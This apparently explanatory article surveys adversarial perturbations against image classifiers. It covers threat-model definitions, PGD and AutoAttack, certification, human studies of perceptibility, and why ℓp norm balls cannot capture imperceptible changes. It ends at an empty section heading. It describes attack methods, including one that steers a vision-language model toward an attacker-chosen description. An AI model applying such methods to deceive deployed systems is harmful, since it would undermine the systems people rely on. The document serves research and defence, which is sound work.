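# Threat models for imperceptible adversarial perturbations, and how far combining them covers the full set

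## Adversarial examples and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a function f that takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, which grows as the correct label's score falls relative to the others.

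*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats a common example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that looks the same to the eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported an early case in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" was enough to make the network mislabel the image. The same perturbation could also cause errors in a second network trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

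Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to the largely linear way they add up their inputs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose an image has 150,000 values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and each value may move by 0.01. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04, while changes whose signs all match the weights shift it by 15. Random testing therefore reveals little about adversarial changes, which are small but far from random. More generally, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing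 the failure.

### The set of allowed changes

An attacker who may submit any input can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, which changes the label without the classifier making a mistake. An attack's success rate therefore means nothing without a statement of which changes count. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point and adds that success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a matter of scientific method, since it must be possible for an experiment to contradict a scientific claim. If the permitted changes are not stated, the claim "this classifier is robust" is either impossible to test or immediately refuted by examples like the bus.

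The statement of permitted changes is the threat model. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, define it as a function

t : 𝒫(ℝⁿ) → 𝒫(ℝⁿ)

where ℝⁿ is the space of images with n pixel values and 𝒫(ℝⁿ) is the collection of all sets of such images. The function takes a set of images and returns the set of images that an attacker may make from them. For a single image x, they write t(x) as shorthand for t({x}).

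An attacker starts from one picture, and earlier definitions of a threat model did too. Jordan and colleagues defined threat models on sets of images so that they could chain them together. Suppose t₁ allows a shift of up to one pixel and t₂ allows faint noise. Then t₁(x) is a set of shifted images, and t₂ has to accept every one of them as a starting point. The result, t₂(t₁(x)), contains each shifted image along with all its noisy versions. A chain of L such steps is the composition t = t_L ∘ … ∘ t₁, which is again a threat model.

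In the same paper, an attack is a function A that depends on the classifier and the threat model. For each image x, it picks one member of t(x), the set of images the attacker may submit under the threat model. The attack succeeds if f(A(x)) differs from f(x), though some definitions also require that the classifier label the original correctly. An attack can fail because t(x) contains no misclassified image or because the attack missed one.

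Many writers use "threat model" more broadly. Carlini and colleagues include the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) does too, and treats the attack strategy separately. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware author, for instance, gains only if a malicious program is labelled harmless. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the network's full parameters, to black-box, where the attacker has at most its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not vice versa.

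The function t covers only capabilities. This narrow sense of "threat model" is useful for asking which changes people notice, because goals and knowledge affect what counts as success and how hard the search is, but don't change t(x).

Stating the set also limits what a defence's designers are claiming. If they claim robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an altered image outside that limit does not break the defence, even if no human could see the alteration. Carlini and colleagues regard such an image as a useful finding about the defence's practical value. A robustness claim can be true and still leave an attacker many options, depending on how many of the relevant altered images t(x) includes.

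### Searching the set

Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat and truck. The usual version of ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

To attack a classifier at an image x with true label y, one looks for the member of t(x) with the highest loss:

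max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in t(x)

Attackers use the loss in place of the error itself because the loss changes gradually as the pixels change, so they can tell which way to move. The main method for this search is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to the field. PGD has three steps.

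1. Starting from x, or from a random point in t(x), compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (which pixels to raise or lower, and how much each matters) and take a small step that increases the loss.
2. If the new image lies outside t(x), project it, that is, replace it with the nearest image inside t(x).
3. Repeat from the new image, usually for tens of rounds or more.

The update is xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η∇L), where η is the step size and P is the projection onto t(x). Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.03, and each step adds 0.02. The pixel goes to 0.52, then to 0.54, and the projection reduces it to 0.53.

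Step 2 needs a set that is easy to project onto. Projection is a simple calculation for norm balls, the most common choice, which limit the total size of the added noise. Nobody has a formula for projecting onto the set of all images that a person could not tell from x. Jordan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching over the settings of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of individual pixels. This works whenever the output varies smoothly with the setting.

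Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that standard PGD can still fail badly, partly because of its fixed step size and partly because of its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computed gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any predicted label, so a network can look more robust while still misclassifying the same inputs.

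The same search also serves as a defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in t(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images, computes the loss on the results, and adjusts θ to lower it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, justify attacking first and adjusting afterwards by Danskin's theorem, a classical result that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. PGD finds that point only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the method works well in experiments, at least against the threat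 model used in training. The choice of t(x) therefore affects how the network is trained as well as how it is tested.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Under the definitions in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), this differs from one minus the attack success rate, because the success rate counts only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network labels 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on a third of those, robust accuracy is 60%.

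Robust accuracy is accuracy under the attacks researchers have tried, and a better attack can only lower it. To make these figures comparable, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that choose the step size automatically and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's scores. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

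They ran it on 49 published models with no random component, and robust accuracy came out below the published figure in all but one case. In 13 cases it fell by more than ten percentage points. The choice of search mattered greatly for one CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. The first PGD variant left the model 89.48% accurate, but the second reduced its accuracy to zero on the same images and with the same allowed changes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three percentage points, ending at 44.04%.

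Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it has become the field's standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a large advance on 44%. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. The 75.28% figure measures accuracy only against one set of small pixel changes, not against a slight rotation or change of tint that falls outside that set.

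The figure is also an average, and a good average can coexist with weak spots that standard test images do not reveal. Jung and Szyller planted training images with deliberately wrong labels, chosen to lie near the network's decision boundary, and then searched for small changes that would restore the true label. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this worked on 91.1% of the planted images that the network had learned to give the false label, while an ordinary targeted attack succeeded on 36.8% of test images. Some of that gap is to be expected because the planted images were mislabelled.

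### Certified robustness

A robust accuracy measured by attack is an empirical claim, while a certificate is a proof that, for a given input x, the classifier returns the same label for every member of t(x). Jung and Szyller point out that the two are refuted differently. A single altered image inside the certified region that changes the label disproves a certificate, but it does not disprove a robust accuracy of 75%, because that figure already includes failures on a quarter of the test set.

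Interval bound propagation is a simple way to build a certificate. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could then produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can cause an error. Because the ranges include combinations of values that no real input would produce, the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

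Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both for two networks on CIFAR-10, again with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first network, trained adversarially, kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verification software could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere below 42%. The second network, trained with certification in mind, had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, which leaves a gap of less than one percentage point. However, its clean accuracy was 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network.

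### Which set?

A certificate removes doubt about whether the search was good enough, but not about whether t(x) was the right set to search. The proof also needs an exact mathematical description of that set. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the set should capture perceptual similarity between images, but used a norm ball and left more comprehensive notions to future research. Two years later, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) objected in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that a limit on the size of the added noise excludes other changes that people may also fail to see. Jordan and colleagues gave small rotations as an example and described the real target as a "perceptual ball" around each image.

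A candidate set can miss that target by leaving out changes that nobody would notice, in which case a defence with an excellent score remains vulnerable to them. It can also miss by including changes that anyone would notice, in which case the defence is penalised for errors that have nothing to do with imperceptibility. Which set should t(x) be if the aim is to include everything a person would not notice?

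## What counts as an imperceptible change

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from a true perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which they define as how different two images appear to people. If the distance is no greater than a threshold ε*, people cannot tell the images apart. The imperceptible set of an image x is then

S(x) = { x′ : d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*(x) }

Laidlaw and colleagues count only the imperceptibly changed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Without that condition, the set depends only on what people can perceive, so it is the same for every classifier.

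The threshold may differ from image to image. Faint speckle that stands out against a clear sky can disappear on a gravel path. The definition determines which changes count as imperceptible, but nobody can compute d* directly, so checking a particular change requires asking people.

Psychologists have long measured such thresholds for simpler stimuli. The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that people detect at least half the time. For many quantities it is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting value, so someone who just notices 2 grams added to 100 would need about 4 grams added to 200. A photograph has a separate just noticeable difference for brightness, tilt, blur and every other kind of change, and d* would have to put them all on one scale.

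Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, build the rates into their definition. They borrow the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography: a function D that looks at one input and outputs 1 if it judges the input adversarial and 0 if not. They then measure

ζ = | Pr[D = 1 on adversarial images] − Pr[D = 1 on unaltered images] |

Perceptibility can be measured as the gap between a viewer's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate matters because a viewer who flags every image has a detection rate of 100% but a gap of zero. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat a gap of exactly zero as an ideal, and offer a looser standard in which the gap only has to shrink quickly as the number of images grows. Since the gap is an average over many images, it can be small even when a few of the changes are obvious.

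### Visible changes that still serve an attacker

People often call a change imperceptible when they mean that it preserves the correct label, looks natural or arouses no suspicion. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates these ideas by sorting attackers according to what they may submit. In its strictest category, indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker is given an image and must return a version that no person could distinguish from the original.

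A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that checks for copyrighted broadcasts, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen if they can still enjoy the fight. Keeping the correct label is a weaker requirement still, since an image labeled "cat" could be replaced with an image of a different cat. Laidlaw and colleagues call a threat model "unrestricted" if it includes every image that people give one label and the classifier another. A panda photograph with a bright sticker in one corner can belong to that threat model, but not to S(x).

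An image looks natural if a viewer who has never seen the original takes it for an ordinary picture. A photograph of a red car, carefully recoloured blue, can look natural even though a viewer who sees the original would notice the change.

Gilmer and colleagues' category of non-suspicious input allows any input that a person would take for a real one, so the attacker doesn't have to start from an original. They imagine a group of people trying to enter a building that has banned them. Cameras compare visitors' faces with a list, while guards who don't know the banned faces watch for odd behaviour. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. What counts as suspicious depends on the setting, and a large change need not look suspicious. For instance, the wind could easily have knocked over a stop sign that is lying on the ground. Gilmer and colleagues point out that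 knocking a sign over is also much easier than altering it subtly, and is certain to defeat a self-driving car's sign detector.

The last two categories are even looser. A content-constrained input only has to carry a payload, such as a spam advertisement or working malware. An unconstrained input can be anything, such as whatever a thief shows a stolen phone to get past its face recognition.

Images in S(x) keep the label, look natural and avoid suspicion about as well as x does, but so do many images outside it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attack that required indistinguishability and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helped an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but the attacker could usually fall back on a more visible change. This is a serious objection to treating S(x) as a model of real attackers. It does not affect the other reason for studying the set,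 which is that a network makes a mistake if it changes its answer when a person still sees the same clear picture of a panda.

### How the test changes the answer

Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people can distinguish two images depends on how long they have to decide and whether they are motivated to look for differences. How the images are shown also matters. Few people would notice a photograph shifted one pixel to the right if it were beside the original, but if one version replaces the other on the same spot of the screen, the whole scene jumps. A slight green tint is easy to see beside the original, but a viewer who sees only the tinted picture may put it down to the lighting. Whether an image belongs to S(x) can therefore depend on the test used.

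Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two images were the same or different, while two more recent studies showed images one at a time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack-V2, which adds noise to an image so that a vision-language model (a model that answers in text about images) describes a different image chosen by the attacker. Viewers saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean", so they knew to look for perturbations.

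When the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels (16/255), viewers flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed at the larger setting. However, viewers flagged altered images more often than clean ones by 40 percentage points at 16/255 and 20.5 points at 8/255, so the noise was often visible even without the original for comparison. Viewers would probably have flagged some of the images that passed if they had seen the originals alongside them.

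In another test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. They told participants that exactly half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to choose the 20 most perturbed. Participants chose 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 84% of those from an attack called AnyAttack. Because everyone had to choose 20 of 40, the four percentages had to average 50% however visible the noise was. The 32% figure is therefore only a comparison with the other three attacks, not a detection rate.

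### A rating study of six attacks

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that recolour or redraw parts of an image without limiting the size of the pixel changes. Many earlier papers called these attacks imperceptible with little or no testing on people. *SCOOTER*'s definition starts with an image x that has one correct label, which the classifier f predicts. An altered version x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions.

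1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. | E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)] | ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance.

Only condition 3 concerns visibility, and it tests whether an image looks natural in the sense used above. It compares people's ratings of images seen on their own, so an altered image can pass even if it differs plainly from its original. Failure is still informative about S(x), because people who rate altered images as less genuine than untouched ones can tell the two groups apart.

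The study used 2,966 ImageNet photographs and a network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. The 346 participants, recruited online, first had to pass a colour-vision test, read an explanation of common editing methods, and spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), plus six images used as attention checks.

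Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 rating points. To choose it, they repeatedly drew subsets of participants from their first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of the real photographs varied between subsets. The tolerance reflects how much groups of raters disagree about real photographs and has no direct link to a threshold of vision.

The study also used an equivalence test instead of a standard significance test. A standard test may find no significant difference between two sets of images only because the sample was too small, so that result does not show that they look alike. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data show that the difference lies within the tolerance. All six attacks failed this test.

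| Attack | Main visible effect | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifted hue and saturation | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | Patches of new colour | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 | 30.8% |
| NCF | Strong recolouring across the image | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | Altered background edges and textures | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 45.2% |
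| AdvPP | Sharpened edges, warped backgrounds | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 8.1% |
| ACA | A new picture loosely based on the original | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 42.8% |

SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. AdvPP has the smallest gap, and even that is more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP also fooled the network least often, while NCF fooled it most often and was the easiest for people to spot.

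Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have needed larger changes to fool this network than an ordinary one, because of how it was trained. The ratings are also averages, so some individual images may have looked untouched. So the study refutes the claim that these attacks are imperceptible at these settings, but a much weaker colour shift could still be invisible.

Good fakes also made people doubt real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, ratings of the real images fell, and participants took about 23 minutes on average instead of 18 or 19. Viewers in the M-Attack-V2 study also mistook more clean images for altered ones when the noise was fainter. A detection rate alone would not measure this effect.

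### Unnoticeable steps that add up

"Looks the same as" is not a transitive relation. A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. For example, if someone brightens a photograph 60 times, by one level out of 255 each time, hardly anyone could see a single step, but the last picture is plainly brighter than the first. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, used relations of this kind to describe preferences, because people who are indifferent between each pair of neighbouring options may still prefer one end of the series to the other. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, gives the example of sugar in coffee, where nobody can taste one extra grain but anyone can taste a thousand.

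Not everyone accepts that looking alike is non-transitive in human perception. *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) argues that it is transitive, because any two things that look alike must share the same appearance. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), a mathematical account of how people discriminate between stimuli, treats the paradox as only apparent and notes that many writers present it as a well-known empirical fact.

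Halpern offers a way to reconcile the two sides by imagining a robot whose sweetness sensor counts grains of sugar in units of ten and can be off by a few grains. Because of this error, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one unit. It always reports cups one grain apart as the same and cups 30 grains apart as different, so its reports are not transitive, even though having the same reading is transitive. The imperceptible set depends on what people can report, so non-transitivity remains a problem for threat models whichever side is right about experience.

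If d* behaves like an ordinary distance and the threshold is constant, two changes that are each just within the threshold can together reach twice the threshold. An attacker who makes another imperceptible change to a member of S(x) may therefore leave S(x). Jordan and colleagues argue that people who overlook small amounts of noise and small rotations separately will probably overlook them in combination. That may be true for particular sizes of noise and rotation, but it does not follow from the definition.

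A long enough series of tiny pixel changes turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. Any classifier that labels both photographs correctly must switch labels somewhere along the way, between two images that nobody can tell apart. So no useful classifier can be robust on S(x) for every x, and requiring robustness only makes sense for images well away from such borderline cases.

### Perturbations that influence choices

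A change that looks slight can also affect what people do. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two altered copies of a photograph, for example of an omelette. They altered one copy to push several neural networks towards classifying it as "cat", and the other to push them towards "truck". Participants could look at both copies for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like one or, in other blocks of trials, the more truck-like one.

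With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, participants chose the copy that the networks favoured on about 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They would be expected to score 52% if they picked up on the perturbation in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose the favoured copy on 85.3% of trials. The effect on people was small but reliable across 389 participants, and it grew as the perturbations increased to 16 levels.

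A general preference for the cleaner or sharper copy cannot explain this result, because people's answers about the same pair changed with the question. The perturbations also did not disguise the object, since people made few errors when classifying single images, even at 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that asking which omelette looks more like a cat is close to nonsensical, and that participants may have understood the question in different ways. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had earlier found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, which fell to near chance after controlling for details such as the answer choices. A bias of two percentage points is also near chance, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear.

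The experiment does not settle whether these 2-level perturbations are imperceptible, because participants compared two altered copies with each other and did not have to say whether they saw a change. They did separate the copies slightly better than chance, which would count as telling them apart under a strict zero-gap standard. But under that standard, a large enough experiment might rule out almost any change. In research on adversarial examples, "imperceptible" usually means that a viewer would not say that something had changed. By that definition, S(x) contains the images that people flag as changed no more often than they flag x itself, within a stated tolerance and under a stated layout, viewing time and set of instructions.

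### Coverage and containment

With those conditions fixed, one can compare any threat model t with S(x). Coverage is how much of S(x) lies inside t(x). Containment means that t(x) includes nothing outside S(x) (t(x) ⊆ S(x)).

A threat model can fail to cover changes that people would barely notice. For example, a threat model that lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels excludes shifting a photograph of a white fence against a black background one pixel sideways. Someone comparing the two versions side by side would see almost no difference, but the pixels along the edge of every fence post change from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0.

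A threat model that lets the attacker rewrite any 100 pixels of a large photograph is not contained in the set of imperceptible changes, because it allows a bright red square, ten pixels wide, in the middle of a white wall. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude adversarial patches from their perceptual threat model because those are visible too.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A threat model that allows no change has perfect containment, and one that allows every image has complete coverage. As t(x) grows, coverage can only improve and containment can only worsen.

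Containment is easier to test than coverage, since researchers can show people images generated from t(x), and a single visible change refutes it. To find a gap in coverage, someone has to think of an imperceptible change that t(x) leaves out, and failing to think of one doesn't show that coverage is complete. There is also no agreed way to measure coverage. Two numbers describe a sideways or vertical shift, but noise can alter every colour value in the image separately, so noise patterns would make up nearly all of any simple count of the images in S(x). A threat model could include nearly 100% of the images in such a count and still omit every small shift, which an attacker can find by trying a few positions.

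## Norm balls and why no radius fits human perception

Almost all the robust accuracies quoted so far come from one family of threat models, the norm balls. A norm ball allows any added noise whose size is at most a fixed radius ε. Write the noise as δ = x′ − x, a list of n changes δ₁, …, δₙ, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The ℓp norm of the noise is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

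and the ball around x is

t(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

with the extra condition that every pixel of x′ stays between 0 and 1. The formula does not work for p = 0 or p = ∞, which have their own definitions in the table.

| Norm | Size of the noise | Noise it allows | Common radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values that change | A few changes of any strength | No settled value |
| ℓ1 | Sum of all the changes | A few strong changes or many faint ones | 12 on CIFAR-10 |
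| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of δ | The same, but strong changes use up the limit faster | 0.5 on CIFAR-10 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | A faint change to every value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet, 0.3 on MNIST |

At these radii, the balls overlap without containing one another. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 127 levels out of 255, well over the ℓ∞ limit of 8.

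Researchers chose the usual norms and radii more from habit than from measurement. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of ℓ∞ to Goodfellow and colleagues, who reasoned that digital devices do not register very small changes because they round each pixel to a whole level. It calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also respond to how many pixels change. The rounding argument covers only changes smaller than one level, but the standard CIFAR-10 radius is eight levels. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those did so because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norm matched human vision. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang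 (2026) report that researchers still often pick the radius arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples.

### What a small ball is good for

Norm balls are popular because they define exactly which altered images are allowed and are easy to compute with. PGD can project onto an ℓ∞ ball by clipping each value to within ε of the original, and onto an ℓ2 ball by shrinking δ to length ε if it is longer. Certificates are also easier, because the pixel ranges at the start of interval bound propagation are exactly an ℓ∞ ball.

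The best argument for norm balls is that if nobody can see any of the changes inside a small ball, every error a network makes there is a fault, even if the ball leaves out other imperceptible changes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained a standard network to tell 200 species of bird apart, and it labelled 73.72% of clean test photographs correctly. When AutoAttack could change each colour value by one level out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.15%. A survey by the same researchers found that people almost always miss changes that small. We can therefore conclude that the network is defective without a better account of human vision.

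This defence works only for a ball small enough to contain nothing visible. It does not justify using a ball to represent S(x), the whole imperceptible set.

### The two-radius argument

A stand-in for S(x) needs both coverage and containment. The case that no ball can have both has three steps.

1. A ball that includes every imperceptible change must have a large radius.
2. A ball that excludes every visible change must have a small radius.
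3. The radius needed for coverage is larger than the radius that containment permits, so no radius achieves both.

No radius fits human perception for an image x if it has an imperceptible altered copy u and a visible altered copy v with ‖u − x‖ ≥ ‖v − x‖, because any ball centered at x that includes u also includes v. Since this argument concerns one image at a time, choosing a different radius for each image does not avoid the problem.

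Take a greyscale picture, 224 pixels square, whose left half is black and right half white. Move the picture one pixel to the right. The boundary moves by one column, so 224 pixels change from white to black and the other 49,952 stay the same. As with the shifted fence in the previous section, hardly anyone comparing the two side by side would notice. The sizes of this change are:

- ℓ0: 224 pixels
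- ℓ1: 224
- ℓ2: √224, or about 15
- ℓ∞: 1

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so a threat model that includes this shift sets no limit. An ℓ2 ball of radius 15 does set a limit, but it still lets an attacker change every pixel by 17 levels.

Painting a black rectangle, 14 pixels by 16, in the middle of the white half while leaving the edge in place also changes 224 pixels from white to black. This change is therefore the same size as the shift under every ℓp norm, including those not in the table, but anyone would see the rectangle. No choice of p or radius can include the shift and exclude the rectangle, because an ℓp norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are.

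Real photographs behave in much the same way. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both still looked like the originals, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed. The changes had an ℓ∞ size of at least 0.87 and an ℓ2 size of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 ball of that radius therefore excludes both pictures. This matters in practice because *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against ℓ∞ noise remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

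Sen and colleagues found a mismatch between norms and perception in a test where one version of an image replaced the other on the screen. Their test included no shifts, so the finding holds even if people do notice a one-pixel shift when images are shown this way.

### Measuring just noticeable noise

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each person saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, stopping when the picture first looked different. They could return to the original at any time. Two of the ten perturbations for each photograph came from standard attacks, and the researchers designed the other eight to change a chosen number of colour values by equal amounts.

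The median sizes at which the ten perturbations of a photograph became noticeable, measured in levels out of 255, were far apart. If people judged changes by some ℓp norm, all ten would become noticeable at the same size.

| Photograph and norm | Less noticeable perturbation | More noticeable perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, ℓ1 | One-step gradient attack: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
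| Macaw, ℓ2 | Every value moved towards mid-range: 4,402 | PGD attack: 1,049 |
| Cat, ℓ∞ | Central block of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Central block of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

On the panda image, a faint change of about 4 levels per value across the whole picture was as hard to notice as a change of 31 levels in 96 scattered pixels, but the faint change's ℓ1 norm was about 120 times larger. An ℓ1 ball large enough to include the faint change would also include scattered dots far stronger than the ones people noticed.

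These comparisons rule out particular norms, and a further test rules out all of them. When a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its ℓp size is a·s^(1/p), so two perturbations with the same s and a have the same size for any p. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 levels and the ones around the eyes at 37. The ℓp sizes at these two thresholds differ by a factor of 1.7 for every p above zero, so no single radius matches both. For p = 0, both perturbations have the same size at every strength, so the norm cannot explain why people notice strong changes and miss weak ones.

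In another anomaly, participants noticed a change to a square block in the middle of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but the same kind of change to the entire picture at a median of 9.5. Under any ℓp norm, changing more values by the same amount makes the noise larger, so they should have noticed the whole-picture change at a lower level. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the block stood out against the black and white fur.

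Of all the measures they tested, the ℓ3 norm varied least across images with just noticeable perturbations, though it still varied a good deal. Duhme and colleagues looked for noise that was both smooth and concentrated in few pixels, and found the best compromise with p between 1.3 and 1.5. They measured smoothness and concentration with formulas and did not test viewers, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the "best" norm depends on the criterion used to choose it.

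Three photographs are a small sample, and participants were told to watch for changes, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other pictures or settings. But one photograph on which equal-sized changes differ in visibility is enough to show that no norm ball matches S(x) for every image.

### How visible the standard radius is

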